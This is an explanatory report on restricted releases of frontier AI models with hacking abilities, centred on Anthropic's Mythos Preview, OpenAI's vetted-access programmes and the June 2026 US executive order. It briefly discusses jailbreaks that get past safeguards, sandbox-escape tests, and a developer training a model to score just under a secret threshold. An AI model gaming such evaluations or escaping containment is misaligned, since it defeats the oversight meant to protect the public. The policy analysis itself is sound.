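# AI models released only to selected users: how companies, the UK, the US and international bodies have handled them

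## What a restricted release is, and which public bodies deal with it

In a restricted release, a developer gives an AI model only to chosen users or organisations instead of the public. Since April 2026 some developers have done this with their frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. They say this is because the models can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them. The first prominent case was Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic gave to a selected group of mostly American firms. Staged release is a related practice in which a developer widens access in steps, with time between them for checks or preparation. A restricted release may be the first step of a staged one, or access may never widen. The developer usually makes the initial decision, and governments have had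 to work out what say they have in it.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, staged release, use on the developer's own servers, use through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can add to most of these levels. For models that can attack software, who gets access matters more than the technical channel, so it helps to arrange the options by user.

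Under the most restricted form of access, only the developer's own staff use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Under the next most restricted, the developer also gives access to trusted partners, organisations it selects by name. They use the model before the public does or instead of the public, as with Mythos Preview.

A wider form of access, such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, is open to anyone who can pass a check. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the programme verifies the identity of people doing potentially high-risk security work, has a separate route for companies, and keeps an invitation-only track for those who need a more permissive model. OpenAI later described expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

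The next level of access is public release with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as automatic filters on requests and answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. A company can also offer the same underlying class of model at two levels of access at once. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic announced a public model, Claude Fable 5, whose protections pass some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. On the same day, it offered the more restricted Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

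At the open end, anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work. Nobody can recall the downloaded weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. A developer that hosts a model can update it or switch it off for everyone, which is why *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of users on a hosted service. Weights can still leak during a staged release. Stability AI tried one for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

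### Why the same model serves defenders and attackers

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, describes how Mythos Preview looks for one. Given a program and a short instruction, it goes through the code, guesses where the weak points are and tests each guess. Its report on a flaw includes a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw. A defender needs the exploit to confirm that the flaw is real and to check the repair, while an attacker needs it to break in.

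Attackers and defenders do the same work up to the last step, so a filter that blocks attackers will also block some defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) says that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that commercial models refused to analyse material from a live attack in July 2026. The company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

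Even if attackers and defenders can use the same tool, it matters who gets it first, because repair is slow. The defender has to find the flaw, confirm it, write a fix and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left open. Mosk cites research on zero-days, the flaws that attackers are already exploiting when the public learns of them, which found that they stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects the attack. Defenders are also slower to take up new tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that critical sectors need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, while attackers do not. Giving defenders the model first is meant to make up for these delays. Just Security gives this head start as the purpose of both Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's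 Trusted Access for Cyber.

Whether current models favour attack or repair is not settled, and it may vary from one kind of software to another. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models in five software environments that they had kept out of public view, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Repair scores beat attack scores in two environments and fell short in three. A repair that stopped the first exploit did not always hold, either: a different exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 later test intervals. (The intervals are not independent of one another, so that ratio is only a rough guide.)

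Some direct evidence on the head start now comes from Mosk, who compared the firms in Project Glasswing with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

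That last share fell because the total number of disclosed flaws grew while the number exploited stayed the same. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not give attackers new material, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Anthropic also chose the firms, and the study could not show whether users installed the fixes.

Fortune (2026) reports that some analysts dismissed limited releases as marketing, though a developer can have both a commercial motive and a sound safety reason. Another objection is that the advantage may be brief. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched US frontier models within months, so restriction gives time for repairs and little else.

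The objection most relevant to governments is about who benefits. Mosk found that independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, moved their searches from the partners' code to other firms' software. That helped the other firms somewhat, but the strongest tool still went to companies already among the largest in the industry. Axios describes the developers as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because they help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities.

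### GPT-2, Bletchley and Seoul

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text. It published a version with 124 million parameters (another word for weights) and held back the full model of 1.5 billion, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside research groups studied the risks. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. At the final release OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse, although one partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. Some researchers thought the delay a wise precaution and others dismissed it, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude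 Mythos*. The comparison with 2026 is imperfect because a head start in cybersecurity gives defenders time to fix vulnerable systems, while the nine-month delay gave OpenAI and its partners time to research a risk that no software patch could remove.

Governments became involved in November 2023, when the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a statement set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and leading developers backed outside testing of frontier models before and after deployment. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes Prime Minister Rishi Sunak as saying that companies should not "mark their own homework". The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that the UK institute would work with an American one of the same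 name. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* reports that 16 companies went further at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. But the companies would define the thresholds themselves, taking input from their home governments "as appropriate". Neither summit gave any government a legal right to see a model.

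### The public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), launched at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute, is the government body that tests frontier models. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government said that the institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI has no statutory right of access to models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it still relies on developers' goodwill.

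Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover every frontier developer.

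The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects its classified networks. President Truman created it by directive in 1952. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gave the NSA a leading part in designing a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. A model that passes the test's threshold counts as a covered frontier model, and the order invites its developer to share it with the government before release. The order directs federal agencies and places no duty on companies.

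The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which bind any developer placing such a model on the EU market. The law firm CMS points out in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that the Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine a developer for failing to make a model available to it for evaluation.

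The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, advises EU institutions and member states and helps them coordinate on cyber threats. Its permanent mandate, set by the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019, gives it no authority over the release of AI models.

The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators to watch for threats to the world's financial system. The G20 countries established it in 2009. Its charter creates no legal obligations, so it can recommend that its members act but cannot give orders to banks or AI developers. It has an interest in restricted releases because banks depend on the same flawed software as other organisations.

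### Four powers over a release

A government may have any of four distinct powers over a model: to see it, to test it, to decide who else gets it, and to stop its release. People can easily say a government "has oversight" of a model when it has only been allowed to see it.

Seeing a model means getting access to it, ideally before the developer releases it. A government can get access by legal right or through a voluntary arrangement, which is an agreement on testing, access or information that a developer may decline without breaking the law. The difference may not be visible while relations are good, but it becomes clear when a developer refuses or a new developer never signs up. The Congressional Research Service identifies such refusals as a possible gap in the US order.

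Besides access to the model, evaluators need time, skilled staff and often a version without its safeguards, since the filters can hide what the model is able to do. Some of the work also requires secret knowledge. The UK government gave this as the reason for having a state institute, saying that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters. Pre-release testing is when an outside body does this work before the developer releases the model. Even a good test does not determine what happens next. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ.

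The power to decide who else gets a model includes choosing trusted partners and removing existing users. This power affects foreign governments and companies most. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that someone else can revoke that access. Most tiered-access schemes let the developer decide who gets access, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the tiers instead.

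Stopping a release means blocking a model before it goes out or forcing its withdrawal afterwards. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of any such power among the gaps in British law. A government may also be able to stop a release with a law written for another purpose. US export controls, for example, can require a licence before a technology goes abroad or to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Such a rule can make a model impractical to offer even at home if the developer cannot tell which users are foreign nationals. Full licensing goes further, because a developer then needs government permission to release a model at all.

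## Claude Mythos Preview: a company chooses who gets access

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It had been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials, but it presented the decision as its own and chose which organisations would get access. The White House tried to influence that choice about three weeks later.

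### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model before announcing it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning of "an upcoming wave of models" whose attacks would far outpace defenders. Anthropic said in its official announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

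Anthropic described three cases, all of which the software's maintainers had since patched. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video library FFmpeg, which many programs use, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into full control of the machine.

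Those examples are hand-picked, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long technical report on the model, gives measurements. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably. However, almost all of its successes used the same two bugs, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, the layer that contains an attacker who gets in.

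Outside testers tested an early version of the model. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that no frontier model had completed before. The testers estimated that the attack would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had weak defences and nobody guarding it. The model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

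Anthropic held the model back at its own discretion. It has a written policy on catastrophic risks from its models, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, it had assessed chemical and biological weapons, and models that act or do AI research on their own, and it judged the catastrophic risks low. It reported the hacking results in a separate chapter. So the policy would not oblige Anthropic to hold back the next model that is equally good at hacking.

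### Project Glasswing's members, money and conditions

Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at launch. Most are large technology companies: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, and Apple. The others are the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some early press reports put the total at around 40, but Anthropic later put it at roughly 50.

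Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups, whose software anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws had fixes. It suggested that an independent body might be better suited to this kind of work in the medium term.

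Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic used automatic detectors to monitor three kinds of use: work with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm; risky work with some legitimate purpose, such as developing exploits; and everyday work that could still do harm, such as searching for vulnerabilities. It blocked none of them. For a public model with strong hacking skills, it planned to block the first kind and much or most of the second. Under Glasswing, Anthropic therefore relied on its choice of partners to prevent misuse that filters would block in a public release. A vetting mistake or a stolen partner account could have given an attacker the model without those filters.

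### The White House objection and the June expansion

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access, for a total of about 120. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* cites an unnamed official as saying that members of the administration told the company they disagreed. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and computing power as the reasons. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* relays a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. The NSA was already using the model, so officials may have been thinking of the government's own share of that capacity.

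Anthropic denied that compute was a constraint and said it was still discussing new participants with the government, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The administration had little legal authority for this, and it objected in private conversations. No licensing law required Anthropic to ask before giving another organisation access, and President Trump had not yet signed Executive Order 14409, which in any case puts no duty on companies. But the government did have leverage over Anthropic. Earlier in the year, talks had broken down over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified settings, and the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation it usually keeps for foreign adversaries. The White House had also considered an order to remove Anthropic's products from government altogether.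 By late April relations were improving, and Anthropic had good reason not to damage them.

The government also depended on Anthropic. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April federal agencies were asking the Office of Management and Budget whether they could use Mythos. The administration was negotiating for its own access while trying to limit access for others.

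On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. This brought the total to about 200, well above the number that White House officials had opposed. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, for several weeks beforehand, but did not explain how the two sides had settled the objection. If the White House delayed the expansion, the delay lasted about five weeks.

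Anthropic chose the new members too. It described them publicly but published no test that an outsider, such as a hospital group or a water company, could use to tell whether it qualified. Each member had to have code on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and for most members Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Members also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not set out. Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications, and others maintain code on which many organisations rely. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not check the selection.

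Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial list of 14 of the countries, which the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. Eight are in Europe (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), and the others are Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and India. All are on friendly terms with the United States. The list includes no country from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, and Anthropic's terms exclude firms in China and Russia. The Financial Times also reported that NATO and the EU agency ENISA had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said it meant to extend its geographical reach much further. Until it did, a country's water or power companies could search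 their systems with this model only if a private company in San Francisco allowed it, and the US government's view affected that decision to some unknown degree.

### OpenAI's vetted users and GPT-5.5

OpenAI had taken a different approach two months earlier. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), it offered fewer restrictions to users who could verify their identity, along with $10 million in credits. A week after the Mythos announcement, it enlarged the programme and, without naming Anthropic, objected to hand-picked lists. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and automate them over time.

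*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how OpenAI's levels of access differ. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for a published flaw and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system is vulnerable. It writes the exploit for a verified defender, but refuses to run it against a live server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant with looser limits, does that. OpenAI gave this variant to a small group of organisations that protect critical infrastructure, so it still selected users by hand, but only at the top level. GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

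OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was available to anybody.

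That comparison makes Anthropic's restriction look more futile than it was. The public version of GPT-5.5 has filters that block much of what those tests measure, while Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview without such blocks. The UK AI Security Institute also first tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and later got stronger results from a newer one.

Still, a company that restricts its own model can't restrict anyone else's. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI takes the GPT-5.5 result to mean that hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. If that is right, any developer whose models get better at programming will build something like Mythos Preview, whether or not it intends to, and how long defenders stay ahead depends on the least cautious developer.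 In June, Anthropic shortened its forecast, expecting many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

The two companies also disagreed on whether filters could make a public release safe. OpenAI said in April that its existing safeguards were good enough for its current models and that it expected the same for its next ones. Anthropic said on 22 May and again on 2 June that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and addressed the problem by blocking cyber work that could help attackers, even when a defender asked for it.

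Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's design. In August, it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, through a product that returns findings and suggested patches but gives no direct access to the model (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The reasoning is that someone who receives only a patch cannot steer the model into writing an attack. Anthropic already ran a verification programme that gave vetted security teams looser limits on its less capable models. In October, it expanded the programme, which takes applications, to three levels and included the Mythos models. It also said that the members of Glasswing, whose closed list it had drawn up in April, would move into one of those levels.

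### How large the jump was

Fortune reported that analysts called limited releases marketing. Evidence can at least partly settle whether Mythos Preview was much better than the models anyone could already use. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to exploit flaws and its ability to find them.

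Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests on exploits into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Many people had seen no gap between the two models because, according to Epoch AI, some early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, and both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

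Much of the lead comes from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one, which uses flawed financial contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth belongs to AISI. Anthropic's involvement is a reason to give some weight to the lower end of that wide interval, though it is no sign that the results are wrong, and the ExploitBench and ExploitGym teams are academics.

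Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, because no test of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. It looked instead at real disclosures from 21 organisations, where serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. A better model would explain the rise, but so would much more searching, which Anthropic was funding with up to $100 million in credits. Mosk's finding that partners more than doubled their disclosures relative to excluded firms has the same limitation, because partners received the credits as well as the model.

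The most telling case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program and some of the most closely examined software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools over the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test, because the maintainers had already used those tools to remove the easier flaws. Still, the result suggests that older models, with enough funding, might have found many of the flaws credited to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter, which saves people a lot of checking.

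Sceptics could also point out that little of Glasswing's work was visible. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, searched the main public catalogue of known flaws and found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing. Anthropic says the software industry normally keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. On that schedule, a programme that began in April would have made few flaws public that spring.

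Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and the evidence on exploits supports that conclusion. This evidence matters most for the decision to restrict access, since working exploits are what an attacker would want from a public release. Anthropic surely gained publicity and paying users from the announcement, but a company with no commercial motive would have faced the same exploit results.

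### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, well within the 90 days, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software. The network company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in the Firefox release two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand vulnerabilities the partners had fixed in total.

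The record is fuller for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic tracks what happens next on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied its first counts to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest counts.

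| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures cover all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos Preview. The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from about 6% to about 12%, but the number without one also rose, from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Some of those will turn out to be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check. Anthropic also probably misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But it counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases the fix, and users may take much longer to install it.

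In June, Garrity criticised Anthropic's record-keeping in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but the complaints are specific. The public ledger of findings had not changed in almost three weeks, and Anthropic had not published ten findings that were past its own 90-day deadline. Garrity calculated that at the pace of the first two months, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the flaws it had already found, and attackers might find some of them first.

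Anthropic agrees that repair is now the bottleneck. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up. In August it created a $35 million fund for open-source security, paid out as credits for its own models. The models can help write patches, but maintainers still need time to review them.

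## The US executive order of June 2026 and its unpublished framework

When White House officials objected to Anthropic's plans for Mythos Preview in late April, they had no formal procedure for doing so. President Trump created one on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. Under this voluntary procedure, developers can show the government a model with strong hacking abilities before other outsiders get it, and choose the first users together with officials. The order left most details to a separate framework, which officials finished two months later and have refused to publish.

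### From a mandatory review to an invitation

In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting all new AI models before they reached the market. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans the week before. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory.

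The version that Trump was due to sign later in May was already voluntary, with a review period of 90 days. The White House cancelled the signing after technology executives had assembled for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order*, by the lawyers Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026). The order that Trump signed in June cut the period to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as "the AI industry's latest victory". Cooper and colleagues attribute the cut to worries in the White House and the industry about it leading to regulation.

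Sixty days is a long time in this market, where GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview by about two weeks. A rival could have overtaken a developer that waited 90 days, which would have been a good reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme. The shorter period makes developers less likely to fall behind by joining, but it also leaves officials less time to test. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

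### What Section 3 sets up

The executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials until 1 August to develop a classified test and a voluntary framework. The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) lead the work.

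The process starts with the test of hacking ability. The NSA's director sets the threshold for a covered frontier model after consulting White House and other security officials. Earlier federal policy, as Cooper and colleagues point out, used the amount of computing power used to train a model. Developers can calculate that themselves, but they cannot tell whether a model passes a secret test, so the framework is meant to let them ask the government while the model is still in development.

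If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Press reports, such as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), often say that the 30 days come before public release. The difference is large for a restricted release such as Mythos Preview, which went to partners on 7 April with no public release to follow. If the order had existed then, its wording would have allowed Anthropic to offer the government access from early March, whereas under the common reading the 30 days would never have started.

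The word "other" also implies that the government is a trusted partner and the first to get access. The order does not address cases where a developer releases a covered model to the public without first giving trusted partners access.

The developer and the government can then choose together which partners get early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

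Section 3 therefore offers the government access to a model, time to test it and a say in who gets it next. It gives officials no power to stop a release, even if the test goes badly. Under its last clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

That clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, while Section 5 preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore did not contradict the order when it used export controls ten days later to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A developer deciding whether to accept the government's invitation has to consider those other powers. According to a source in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

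### The NSA instead of CAISI

The order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI already has agreements with developers. The lead agencies must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the NSA decides what is covered.

The order does not explain this choice, but there is a reasonable case for it. The NSA defends classified networks, so it knows how foreign states attack them. A realistic test of hacking ability may use flaws and methods that the government keeps secret, and the NSA has the cleared staff and secure systems to handle them. Secrecy also helps because a developer that knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold.

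Representative Lori Trahan opposes the arrangement and has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. She argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it decides which models the government may ask to see early and has its own reasons for wanting to see them. Unpatched flaws are useful for its spying, and it was already using Mythos Preview in April. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The order requires limits on how the government uses a model it receives, but leaves those limits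 to the framework.

The case for involving the NSA is strongest for the test and much weaker for the rest of the process, because deciding how long a review should last or how a company can object to the result doesn't require secret knowledge of hacking.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to handle the flaws that models find. Its members are to coordinate their searches so that they do not duplicate work, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which to patch first. This could help with the backlog of repairs that Project Glasswing ran into, although someone would still have to write the patches.

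The White House announced the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it. Participation is voluntary and creates no duty to report anything, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a note by the law firm K&L Gates. The firm expects the clearinghouse to focus early on banks and other financial institutions.

The framework was legally vulnerable from the start because protections for companies that share information about flaws and attacks were due to expire on 30 September. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields these companies from some lawsuits and limits disclosure of what they share. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit seeking the framework's release, quotes an administration official as saying that without these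 protections "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate passed a stopgap bill that would extend them only to 11 December.

Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had made no specific request for clearinghouse funding for 2027, and that the order relies on existing budgets. The same uncertainty affects another part of Section 2, which directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Anthropic's first list of partners had mostly left out these defenders.

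### What officials showed the companies in August

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with companies at the White House. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, as Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Google also attended, according to Nolan, whose source said that only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion of the framework itself. Nolan also reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

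The public knows about the framework's contents only through people who attended or heard about these meetings. Several of them told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one the public cannot download) that has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

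This differs from the order, which refers only to a model's cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who separately confirmed the exemption. The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because an open model cannot be recalled, so only a check before release could work. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because it spares American open-weight developers a delay that their Chinese competitors would not face, as Washington cannot bring those competitors into a voluntary scheme. Nolan found that some open-weight developers nevertheless fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were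 considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

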